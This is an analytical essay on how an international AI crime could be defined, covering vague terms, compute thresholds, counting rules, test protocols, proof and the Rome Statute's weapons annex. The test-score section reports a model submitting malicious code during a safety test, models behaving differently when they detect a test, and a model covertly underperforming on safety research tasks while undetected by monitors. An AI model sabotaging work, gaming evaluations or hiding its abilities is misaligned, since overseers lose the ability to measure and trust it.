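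The sponsors' argument supports giving powers to a regulator better than it supports creating a crime. A regulator can halt a project on a broad suspicion and let it resume a month later if the suspicion was wrong, but a court can imprison someone only on proof that the project was unlawful when it began, or at least when the accused took part in it.

Some critics of the bill accept regulation. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and supports an AI agency, but he rejects a permanent, unilateral ban. An international crime would be less unilateral, but it would also be permanent unless the drafters gave it an end date.

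Drafters can narrow a description without using numbers by requiring several characteristics at once. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises an American bill from 2025 that would set up a programme to assess advanced AI, including systems that can work alone for long stretches, equal or surpass human thinking in most domains, and possibly rewrite themselves to escape human control. If a crime required all three characteristics, each phrase would still be vague, but a developer would only have to be sure of avoiding one. A company that built an excellent research assistant with no means of modifying itself would fall outside the crime, however a court interpreted "most domains". Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the same company would have to be sure of avoiding all six precursors.

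### Severe, widespread and wanton

The proposed crime of ecocide also relies on general words, and lawyers have argued about them for several years. A panel of experts convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation, a campaign group, finished its definition in June 2021. According to Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Rome Statute of the International Crime Court*, Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa submitted an amendment to add the crime on 9 September 2024, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared its support in October. The Assembly of States Parties has not adopted the amendment.

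The panel's definition requires an "unlawful or wanton" act, committed with knowledge that it is likely to cause severe damage that is also either widespread or long-term. The panel defines "severe" as, roughly, very serious harm to any element of the environment, which replaces one adjective with another. "Widespread" is better defined because it includes damage that crosses a state boundary, which a court can establish as a fact.

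Omitting a single word can change what a definition covers. Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's version leaves out "either", so that the damage must be "severe and widespread or long-term". A prosecutor could read that as covering any long-term damage, even if it is not severe. If the omission were in the Statute itself, a court would probably resolve the ambiguity in the accused's favour under Article 22(2), but only after the defence had spent months on the case.

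The most troublesome word is "wanton", which the panel defined as reckless disregard for damage that would be clearly excessive in relation to the expected social and economic benefits. Killean, in *Should Ecocide Be Added to the Rome Statute?*, supports the crime cautiously but thinks this test would make prosecutions very uncertain. The prosecutor would have to prove that the accused knew of the likely harm and recognised that it was clearly excessive. Killean would drop "clearly" and consider a simpler test, such as whether the risk was unjustified. The law professor Darryl Robinson, whom she cites, defends weighing harm against benefits, because a law that ignored the benefits would criminalise too many people.

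For AI, the weighing would be close to impossible. Developers expect their systems to cure diseases, and Casar himself speaks of "medical breakthroughs". A judge would have to weigh a possible cure for cancer against a chance of human extinction that experts put anywhere from negligible to very high. A drafter should therefore not use "wanton" for AI, whatever its merits in environmental law.

People usually answer complaints about vagueness by pointing out that the Statute already contains the same words. Killean quotes the war crime in Article 8(2)(b)(iv), which covers launching an attack knowing that it will cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment". The damage must be "clearly excessive" compared with the expected military advantage. Article 8 also punishes extensive destruction of property carried out "unlawfully and wantonly".

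This reply shows that states will accept such words in a treaty, but not that the words are clear. Killean reports one scholar's view that requiring all three kinds of damage sets the bar too high for war but may be right for ecocide. A member of the expert panel takes the opposite view. Other treaties do little to clarify the words. The states that negotiated a 1976 ban on manipulating the environment as a weapon understood "long-lasting" to mean a period of months, or about a season, while lawyers usually take "long-term" in the 1977 rules on warfare to mean decades. The Court has never convicted anyone of the environmental war crime, so its judges have not had to choose between these meanings.

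Killean thinks the principle of legality is harder to satisfy for environmental crimes than for forced marriage, where courts have been flexible because the conduct is universally abhorrent. Environmental law often lacks clear prohibitions and leaves national governments to balance nature against the economy. AI has even fewer clear prohibitions to build on.

### Postericide

The political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposed a crime whose definition does not mention any technology. In *Endangering humanity* (2017), she argued that international law should punish "postericide", meaning intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the extinction or near-extinction of humanity. She was thinking mainly of climate change. The crime does not require anyone to die, since its purpose is to protect present and future people from being put in danger.

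For AI, the name meets Corsi's demand for fair labelling better than "crime against humanity" does. It also could not go out of date, because it would cover a dangerous system built by methods that nobody has thought of yet.

This definition would serve judges less well than the American bill's, because a conviction would depend on whether the conduct was "fit to" cause extinction. In existing trials, experts can testify about what shelling does to a town because armies have shelled towns before. Nobody has observed AI causing extinction, and specialists differ widely on how likely it is. Even supporters of the American bill quoted in Fortune differ. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, calls an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path, while Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says only that superintelligence could go "extremely right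 or extremely wrong". If a court had to choose between such opinions to convict a developer, the developer could not have known when the training run began whether it met the definition.

If the mental element were recklessness, the accused would have to have been aware of the risk. An executive who had signed public warnings about extinction would therefore be easy to convict, while a rival who ran the same project but sincerely thought the danger was nonsense would have a good defence. This would discourage executives from giving warnings.

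McKinnon's idea is more useful as a statement of why the crime exists. The Statute could mention the danger of extinction in a preamble or in an added requirement that narrows the crime. For example, it could prohibit a precisely described system and also require that the accused knew the system posed a danger to humanity at large. The vague phrase would then protect the accused, because prosecutors would have to prove this knowledge as well as show that the system met a clear definition.

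### General words in the existing crimes

The general words that judges have applied successfully mostly separate international crimes from other conduct that is already criminal. A crime against humanity, for example, must be part of a "widespread or systematic" attack on civilians. "Widespread" refers to the scale of the attack and the number of victims, and "systematic" to how organised it was. Judges have had little difficulty with these words, and the convictions of Ongwen and Abd-Al-Rahman both depended on them. No sharp line separates a widespread attack from a smaller one, but a militia leader who orders his men to kill villagers knows that killing them is a crime. The only open question is whether it is also an international crime.

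The word "severe" has survived in the definition of torture for similar reasons. Courts have a long record of rulings on what counts as severe pain, and an interrogator who beats a prisoner still acts unlawfully if the pain is slightly less than severe. Under the Elements of Crimes, the accused need only have known the facts, and need not have personally judged the suffering to be "severe". But an AI developer often cannot know the corresponding facts about what a model can do until training has finished.

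The Statute also uses general words to define aggression, which requires a "manifest violation" of the United Nations Charter, and the environmental war crime. No court has tried anyone under either definition. They are poor precedents for an AI crime because nobody knows whether they work.

Running a large computation is lawful and ordinary. If a crime were defined in the American bill's words, as developing a system with a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, only that phrase would separate a criminal from an engineer at work. People in a borderline case may therefore have done nothing wrong, unlike those in a borderline case of "widespread", who have already committed murder.

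The open clause on "other inhumane acts", on which Ongwen's conviction for forced marriage rested, works because judges and the person committing the act can compare it with listed crimes such as murder, enslavement and torture. Killean recommends the same structure for ecocide: a general definition, some examples, and a residual category for new kinds of harm.

The American bill comes close to that structure, with a general phrase and six characteristics, but the characteristics are about as vague as the phrase they are meant to explain. An open clause for AI could work only if its examples were as definite as murder, and "deceiving humans" is not. To make it that definite, a drafter would have to add measurements to the words, specifying how much deception counts, on which test and compared with whom.

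## Defining the crime by computing power or test results

A drafter could define the crime by the amount of computation used to train a system or by the system's score on a test, which could settle some of the questions that general words leave to a judge. A company knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts, because it has to pay for the chips, but it learns the test score only once there is a system to test.

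### How to estimate training compute

In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on the European Union's AI Act, with an annex on estimating training compute. For some language models, the annex gives the common estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token as a formula:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens, including repeats. About two of the six steps process the token (a multiplication and an addition), and about four calculate how to adjust the parameter.

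Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An investigator who does not know the model's design can use the Commission's other method, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they reached. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. About 4,000 of them, running at half that speed, would take 37 days to do 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

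The law should limit the number of operations that the chips perform and let expert witnesses estimate that number, rather than include the formula itself. The Commission offers the formula only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token, and many large models use only a small share of theirs at a time. Suppose a model has 700 billion parameters but uses only 35 billion of them on each token. Training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but putting the full 700 billion into the formula gives a figure twenty times as high.

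### What the existing figures trigger

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would make the 70-billion-parameter run illegal. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and this run is more than six times that size. The developer would have to stop after about 2.4 trillion tokens. The draft also prohibits post-training (further training of a model after its main run) above 10²³ FLOP. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. By MIRI's estimate, 16 H100 chips take about a week to do that much computation, so hobbyists would not exceed this limit by accident.

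The current European and Californian figures are not bans.

| Law or draft | Figure in FLOP | What happens above it | The run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²² | Inspectors must approve the run | Above |
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ | Prohibition | Above |
| EU guidelines | 10²³ | Model probably counts as general-purpose, with duties on documentation and copyright | Above |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to test, report and secure the model | Below |
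| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Duties to publish safety information and report serious incidents | Below |

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is less capable than the law presumes. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Californian law carries civil penalties (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Under either law, a company that complies may train as large a model as it likes.

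The International Criminal Court could not adopt the European presumption. Article 67 of the Rome Statute protects defendants against any reversal of the burden of proof, so the court could not require the accused to show that a large model was harmless. MIRI's draft has a similar problem, because it presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorization and beyond the limits is aiming at superintelligence. A definition could avoid both presumptions by making the oversized training run itself the offence, whatever the developer hoped to build.

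People would then go to prison for some runs that were harmless. MIRI deliberately chose a low limit, since nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and described its numbers as guesses. It counted between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. As a precedent for a numerical cap, it cites the 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. That treaty bound governments, and an engineer facing prison has a stronger claim than a government to a limit that somebody can justify. Article 22 would still allow a cautious limit, because legality requires a crime to be clearly defined but doesn't require every instance of it to be dangerous.

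### Rules for counting

"Training compute" used to be fairly easy to define. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training, a model's main run on a large body of data, made up 90 to 99% of the total when the EU drafted its law. Companies now use much more compute for later stages and for producing training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that thresholds need accounting standards because it is ambiguous what a developer should count.

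The Commission's annex contains the most detailed rules in use. Its general principle is that companies should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission did not attempt a complete list because the methods change too quickly. That is reasonable for a regulator, since companies can ask it for guidance. A criminal definition would need to resolve each of the following problems.

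**Number format.** Chips can calculate with numbers of 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. Shorter numbers are less exact but allow more operations per second. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP and defined FLOP as 32-bit operations. On a strict reading, a run that used only 16-bit numbers would contain no FLOP, however large it was. MIRI's draft counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, but does not explain how to convert between them. A run of 6 × 10²³ 32-bit operations would exceed a limit of 10²⁴ if each counted as two 16-bit operations, but not if each counted as one.

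The Commission counts every operation once, whatever its format, and that rule would be the easiest for a court to apply. If the law gave no counting rule, a strict reader would probably count each floating-point operation once but leave out integer operations, which are a different kind of arithmetic. California's law includes both by covering "integer or floating-point operations".

Suppose a company spends 8 × 10²³ FLOP on a model that turns out badly, deletes it and starts again with the same amount. Under a ban on any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a strict reader would count two lawful runs. If the engineers had restarted from a saved copy of the failed model, the earlier computation would have contributed to the new model, and a prosecutor could fairly call it a single run. The Commission also doesn't count computation from experiments that only taught the engineers something. A run meant to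 reach 10²⁵ FLOP that a power cut stopped at 5 × 10²³ could be an attempt under Article 25 if the prosecutor could prove the plan.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to a problem and engineers adjust its parameters to favour the answers that scored well. The adjustments are training on any reading, but it is less clear whether producing the answers is too. Producing them takes about two operations per parameter per token, so 10 trillion tokens of answers from the 70-billion-parameter model take 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training on the best tenth of them takes another 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP. If the law set a single limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for this stage, the developer would be guilty only if producing the answers counted. MIRI defines a training run as a "computational process" that optimizes parameters, which probably includes producing the answers because the process cannot work without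 them. If the law just used the word "train", a strict reader would leave that computation out.

The text of MIRI's draft separately prohibits "any post-training run" above 10²³ FLOP, but according to the commentary, this limit is meant for models that existed before the agreement. A company that pre-trained a new model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP and then used 2 × 10²³ FLOP on reinforcement learning would break the rule as written. Judges who followed the Katanga method could conclude from the commentary that the rule was not intended to cover such training, and the accused would have a good chance of acquittal.

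Companies often train a model on synthetic data, such as text that another model has written. The Commission counts the computation used to generate this text unless the text is publicly available. This includes computation for discarded text, so a company that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the computation for all 100. Without such a rule, a strict reader would count none of this computation, because generating text is not the same as training a model on it.

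**Distillation and merging.** The Commission does not count the computation that trained the "teacher" model in distillation, which settles the ambiguity in the developer's favour but leaves a known loophole. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends that lawmakers assume that reusing a model in this way cuts the computation needed by a factor of up to about ten. A definition could include that multiplier, and anyone reading it strictly would have to apply it. But a developer who had saved only half the computation could then go to prison for operations that nobody performed. Counting the computation used to train the teacher would be fairer, provided the accused knew the figure.

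For merged models, the Commission adds up the computation used to train each one, so merging two models trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each produces a model that counts as 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under MIRI's definition, simply averaging two models' parameters probably isn't a training run, because it involves no search or learning. A strict reader would count only the few operations in the merge, if any.

**Runs split between firms.** One firm could train a model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP and sell it to another, which continues training with the same amount. If the limit applies to each run, a court reading it strictly would acquit both firms' engineers unless the prosecutor could prove a common plan. California's law counts computing power used for later changes to an existing model toward the total, but it defines a covered developer by the computing power that "the person has used". The second firm could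 therefore argue that only its own share counts.

A limit on the model's cumulative total, as in the EU, would close this loophole and also stop a single firm from dividing its training into many small runs. But without an exception, it would absurdly criminalize small adjustments to existing large models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Under a cumulative limit of 10²⁴, a student who adjusted a copy of it on one chip would be guilty, because the total was over the limit before the student began. Such adjustments, called fine-tuning, typically need less than 1% of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The Commission holds a company responsible for someone else's model that it modifies only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. A crime would need a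 similar minimum contribution, and MIRI's 10²³ limit on post-training could serve as one.

### A fixed limit and improving methods

The faster engineers reduce the computation needed to train an equally good model, the sooner a fixed limit goes out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that estimated this computation falls by a factor of two to six each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models that reached the same ability at different dates and found a median reduction of about a factor of ten each year. Individual comparisons ranged from two to 400, and the paper called this method "quite unreliable".

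For a drafter, the range matters more than the median. Suppose states ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and leave the limit unchanged for three years. If efficiency doubles each year, the largest lawful run will produce a model that would take 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP with today's methods. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the equivalent is about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and if it grows tenfold, 10²⁷. The *International AI Safety Report* estimated in February 2026 that the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. The same legal limit could therefore either keep AI below the current frontier or let companies go well beyond it.

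States could lower the limit each year to offset gains in training efficiency. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, they would have to lower the limit to about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP after three years to keep the ability of permitted models constant. Sixteen H100 chips could exceed that in half a week, so the crime would cover the small users whom MIRI wanted to leave alone.

This projection may exaggerate the problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the gains appear only in large runs. An earlier estimate put the total gain over a decade at 22,000 times, but for small runs of around 10¹⁶ FLOP it may have been only 20 times. The paper also attributes 72% of the gains at 2023 scales, measured logarithmically, to a single change, the switch to the transformer design that language models now use. If progress comes in a few big jumps, a limit that falls by the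 same fraction every year will be too strict in most years and too loose after a breakthrough. MIRI proposes prohibiting research into better methods as well, which would presumably slow the erosion but would also need its own criminal definition.

According to Pistillo and Villalobos, an early version of a 2024 California bill tried to account for gains in efficiency by covering any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" to one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. That wording would not go out of date, but a developer would have to predict a model's performance before training it. Legislators replaced it with a fixed number of operations and a minimum cost, and the governor vetoed the bill.

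The largest companies keep training bigger models. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos knew of around 20 models above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold and none above 10²⁶. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that tens more would soon pass the EU threshold and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. This is a problem for the EU because its threshold is supposed to identify the most advanced models. It would not be a reason to raise the limit in a criminal ban, because a training run does not become safer when many companies can afford it.

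### Computation after training

Companies can also get better results from a finished model by increasing *inference*, the computation it does each time someone uses it. For instance, they can have it produce many answers and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference than would normally be efficient usually reduces the training computation needed by a factor of about 100. For mathematics and coding, they thought far larger increases in inference could reduce it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

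*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an example of the same size, in which an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training may need only 10²⁴ with heavy inference. Ansari found that none of the European, American and British rules on compute addressed inference, and a strict reader would not count it toward a limit on training.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) reports that companies use about four times as much computation for inference as for training, and argues that policymakers should count both. Counting inference would work badly in a criminal definition because total inference mostly measures how popular a model is. A harmless homework assistant with a hundred million users would soon pass any limit, while a secret weapons project with ten users would not.

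A limit on the computation used to answer each question would track the danger more closely. The 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a ten-million-token answer takes 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. But users could avoid a limit of 10¹⁸ FLOP by splitting the question in two, and a court reading the definition strictly would have to treat the halves as separate questions. The offender might also be a customer who had never trained a model. A limit on computation therefore probably has to leave inference uncovered.

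### Test scores as the definition

MIRI would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but it settled for limiting computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Better algorithms and more computation at inference can make a model more capable without any increase in training computation. Tests avoid much of this problem because they measure abilities directly. A test can reveal that a model is able to break into a bank's network, however its developers built it. But the score also depends on how the tester runs the test.

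An AI system's test score can depend heavily on the test setup. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test set in unfamiliar interactive environments, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard one. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified these results, which are quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

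If the law prohibited any system that scores above 75% on ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's model would be illegal and OpenAI's would be lawful on the standard setup, but both would be illegal on the adapted setup. If the law did not specify a setup, a strict reader would probably use the standard one, and OpenAI's executives would not be convicted.

A drafter might try to avoid this by prohibiting any system that "can" score above 75%. Then an outsider who found a better setup could make a lawful model illegal without any change to its parameters. The company might have tested the model honestly and got 60%. Its executives would lack the required knowledge at first, but once they had read about the outsider's result, they would be committing a crime by keeping the model.

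The law therefore has to include the test protocol. It would have to specify the version of the test, the software and tools the model may use, the computation and number of attempts allowed for each task, the scoring method and who runs the test, because a change in any of these can move a score across the legal threshold. The European Commission warned in its guidelines that outside evaluators might at first use inconsistent methods, and planned to take this into account in enforcement, but a criminal court could do so only by acquitting.

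States can publish a test's protocol more easily than its questions. If the questions are public, companies can train their models on them, and a model may score highly only because it has seen the answers. If the questions are secret, developers cannot check beforehand whether a system is lawful, even though the principle of legality requires law to be accessible. States could publish the protocol with sample questions and let developers submit a model to an official laboratory for a binding result, but developers would still have to build the model before they could get that result.

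The test would also go out of date. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, the leading models scored under 1% when the test appeared in March 2026, while people could solve all its environments. Eight months later, one model had a perfect score on the adapted setup. A legal threshold of 75% might have seemed distant in March, but companies reached it before states would have had time to ratify an amendment. ARC-AGI-3 also measures reasoning on puzzles, so a score of 75% is little evidence of whether a system could attack a power grid. Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge are more relevant to the danger but need the same kind of protocol.

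Some models behave differently when there are signs of a test. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute later repeated the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often but stated more often that they were in a test. It is hard to tell from these results whether the newer models are safer or only better at recognising tests.

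A model's test results can depend on how the examiner describes the task. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks described as either safety research or research into greater capabilities. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the other, and it did not disclose that it was holding back. OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect this. If the legal threshold were 13%, the same model would be legal or illegal depending on which description the examiner used.

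Both effects would mostly help the accused, because a low score leads to acquittal. They are therefore a smaller problem for fairness than for safety. A company might also deliberately train a model to fail the official test, and would benefit from doing so if the definition relied only on the score. An examiner can try to recover hidden abilities by training the model further, but the defence would then ask whether that training had created them.

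### Proof beyond reasonable doubt

Computation leaves physical evidence, such as chip purchases, electricity bills and data centre records. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's science service, covers ways of verifying both declared and undeclared training runs. Undeclared runs would be harder to prove. Suppose investigators know that a company ran 1,000 H100 chips for 40 days. If the chips averaged half their peak speed, they did 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is over MIRI's limit. If they averaged a quarter, they did about 8.5 × 10²³, and the run was lawful. The prosecutor would need the company's internal logs to establish the average speed, and to show that the chips were training a model rather than running a finished one for customers.

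The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure. With an error that large, an estimate would have to reach about 1.43 × 10²⁴ FLOP before a court could be sure that a run had passed 10²⁴. Borderline cases would end in acquittal, but even with a 30% error, the 70-billion-parameter run would have used more than four times the limit.

A test score also has a margin of error. If a model answers 78 of 100 independent questions correctly, chance could easily account for the three points above a 75% threshold. The standard error, which measures how much the score would vary between such tests, is about four points. With 2,500 questions it would be less than one point, and a score of 78% would be strong evidence that the model exceeds the threshold. The prosecutor would also need the exact model as it was on the date of the alleged crime, because companies often update their models.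 The examiner would have to use the setup that the law specified at that time, since a better one might not have existed then.

It is easier to prove that the accused knew how much computation a training run would use than that they knew a model's test score. Engineers plan a large run in detail and somebody has to approve the budget, so documents will usually give the expected number of FLOP, though a junior engineer may not have seen them. For a test score, the prosecutor would have to show that the accused knew the official result, or at least the result of a company test that followed the same protocol.

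According to AGORA's text of the Californian law, from 2027 a state department must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell before training that they are covered, whether the check is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are also useful for comparing compute thresholds with test scores. A compute threshold with full counting rules meets all three fairly well. With a test score, developers cannot tell before training whether they are covered, and the check is simple only if an official laboratory does it.

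Computation is a poor measure of danger, however. A large training run on weather data may be harmless, while a small one on stolen weapons research may be dangerous. MIRI's draft addresses the harmless cases by letting officials exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that regulators should keep updating such thresholds and use other metrics alongside them. A regulator can treat a large run as a reason to investigate further, but if the run itself is the crime, a court can convict someone without considering whether it was dangerous.

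Drafters could use computing power to define one offence and test results to define another. The first could prohibit training a model with more than a set amount of computation, which the developer knows beforehand. The second could cover anyone who releases a system or keeps running it after an official test has shown a prohibited ability. A company could avoid the second offence by never submitting its models for testing, so states would have to make the test compulsory, probably for every model above a compute threshold lower than the one for the training offence.

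## Putting technical lists in an annex to the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute defines genocide in fewer than 100 words. Counting rules and test protocols, which have to cover number formats, failed runs and merged models, would not fit in an article of that length, but they could go in a technical annex. The Statute has provided for an annex since 1998, to accompany a war crime about weapons. States have never written it, so the Court has never been able to try anyone for that crime.

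### The weapons clause

Article 8(2)(b) lists war crimes in conflicts between states. In the official text that the United Nations (2002) published, three entries name particular weapons: poison, "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", and bullets that expand in the body. The next entry, numbered (xx), is general. To convict someone under it, judges would have to find that the accused used a weapon or method of warfare that meets three conditions:

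1. It is "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", or it is inherently indiscriminate, in violation of the law of armed conflict.
2. It is already "the subject of a comprehensive prohibition".
3. States have added it to the annex by amending the Statute.

Roughly, a weapon causes unnecessary suffering if it hurts soldiers more than is needed to put them out of action. It is indiscriminate if nobody can use it against soldiers without also endangering civilians. Dahl (2017), in *ICC Statute Article 8(2)(b)(xx)*, traces the crime of using such weapons to the Hague Regulations of 1907 and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and notes that the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda never ruled on whether a specific weapon fits either description.

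An annex would remove most of this uncertainty, because a soldier could look up the weapon in a list. But the clause covers indiscriminate weapons "provided that" they are in the annex, so on a strict reading a weapon must be both indiscriminate and listed. On that reading, someone accused of using a listed weapon could still argue that it was not indiscriminate.

### Nuclear weapons and the 1998 compromise

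On 10 July 1998, a week before the Rome Conference ended, its officers circulated a proposal with a longer list of weapons. According to a United Nations (1998) press release, the list named biological and chemical weapons. It also covered any other weapon that states later banned comprehensively, once the Assembly had made a "determination" of the ban. The list did not include nuclear weapons. The news agency IPS reported that several sides seemed willing to accept the provision on later bans.

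Many delegations were unhappy with the list itself. In the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 33rd Meeting* (1998), India called the omission of nuclear weapons a "shameful compromise". Syria found it incomprehensible that the Statute would prohibit chemical and biological weapons but leave out "the most pernicious of all weapons". The United States worried about later additions and wanted each change to be approved first by every state whose nationals it would cover.

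In the last days of the conference, negotiators answered the complaint about unequal treatment by removing biological and chemical weapons as well. They also narrowed the general clause so that it could cover nuclear weapons only if states amended the Statute to list them. Schabas explains that some states without nuclear weapons thought it hypocritical to exempt only those weapons, since chemical weapons were the "poor man's" weapon of mass destruction. Dapo Akande, an international lawyer at Oxford, quotes this explanation in a 2013 blog post, which appears in DIPublico's *Can the ICC Prosecute for Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria?*

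India again tried to have nuclear weapons listed by proposing an amendment, but the conference did not accept it. The Acronym Institute (1998) quotes India's complaint that the international community had decided that using nuclear weapons was not a crime. Other states disagreed about what the conference had decided. According to the ICC Review Conference blog's *Prohibited Weapons and the Belgian Amendment* (2010), France declared when it ratified the Statute that Article 8 concerns only conventional weapons, while New Zealand declared that such a limit would be inconsistent with humanitarian law.

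### Why the annex is still empty

States could have listed chemical and biological weapons from the beginning, because treaties already banned both. Belgium circulated a draft annex in February 2009, but by October it had turned the draft into direct amendments to Article 8. According to the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Bureau on the Review Conference* (2009), Belgium did this to make sure that each new crime would apply only to states that had specifically accepted it.

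Mexico had a different reason to avoid the annex. In 2009 it proposed a separate crime of using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It thought that listing the weapons in the annex would require a treaty banning them, and none existed. The International Court of Justice had said in 1996 that their use would generally be illegal. But *The Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice* (Burroughs, 1999) explains that there was no express worldwide ban, because the nuclear powers had resisted one.

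The annex therefore has no advantage for a state that wants to add a weapon, because adding one requires an amendment either way, and the annex also requires the weapon to be under a comprehensive prohibition. In 2010, the ICC Review Conference blog called the clause an "empty shell" and criticized the Statute for covering nineteenth-century weapons but not twenty-first-century ones.

### The 2017 amendments

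In 2009 Belgium proposed amendments covering biological and chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines, blinding lasers and weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect. Each would have made it a crime to use the weapons "as defined by and in violation of" another treaty. The amendments did not attract enough support, and the 2010 review conference only extended the existing bans on poison, gas and expanding bullets to civil wars.

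A later Belgian proposal described the weapons in the text of the Statute itself and left out chemical weapons. The ICC Assembly of States Parties adopted three of the four proposed crimes by consensus on 14 December 2017, in its *Resolution on amendments to article 8 of the Rome Statute* (2017). One delegation disassociated itself, according to the working group's report to the Assembly, and the proposal on mines stayed on the group's agenda. The size of each treaty's membership does not explain why mines were left out, since 156 states had joined the treaty on mines by July 2009 and only 94 had joined the protocol on blinding lasers.

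The four definitions use different techniques, and each leaves something out.

| Weapon | How the definition identifies it | What it probably leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons and toxins | By what they use: biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production" | Very little that contains such an agent |
| Undetectable fragments | By their "primary effect", injury from fragments that X-rays cannot detect | A bomb with some plastic parts that kills mainly by its blast |
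| Blinding lasers | By purpose: "specifically designed" to blind permanently, as at least one of their combat functions | A laser rangefinder that happens to blind a soldier |
| Anti-personnel mines (not adopted) | By their trigger: the presence, proximity or contact of a person | An anti-vehicle mine that also explodes when somebody tampers with it |

An early draft of the text on biological weapons covered those "designed to use" biological agents. The Assembly of States Parties working group replaced this with "which use", because that was more inclusive, and a prosecutor would not have to prove what the designer intended. For lasers, the drafters kept the designer's purpose in the definition, since armies also use lasers to measure distances and guide missiles. The definition also specifies "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with corrective lenses, so a laser designed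 only to blind people looking through binoculars would seem to be lawful.

The wording on lasers would be a bad model for AI. If the crime covered only systems "specifically designed" to attack computer networks, it would not cover a company that trained a general model and then found that it could attack them. Most dangerous abilities may well arise in this way. A "primary effect" test would not help either, because a model that can write essays, plan holidays and hack into banks' computer systems has no primary effect.

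The wording on biological weapons would work better. If the annex prohibited any system with a specified test result, "whatever its method of production", engineers could not escape liability by merging or distilling models, and a judge could convict them without reasoning by analogy. The phrase would be useless in an annex that relied on a compute threshold, because such a threshold is itself a rule about the method of production.

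All these weapons crimes punish use in war, and none covers a scientist who only builds the weapon. Belgium's 2009 proposal on chemical weapons would have gone a little further by covering "any military preparations" to use them, but states did not adopt it. An AI crime that applied at the training stage would therefore have no precedent among the Statute's weapons clauses, even if it borrowed their drafting.

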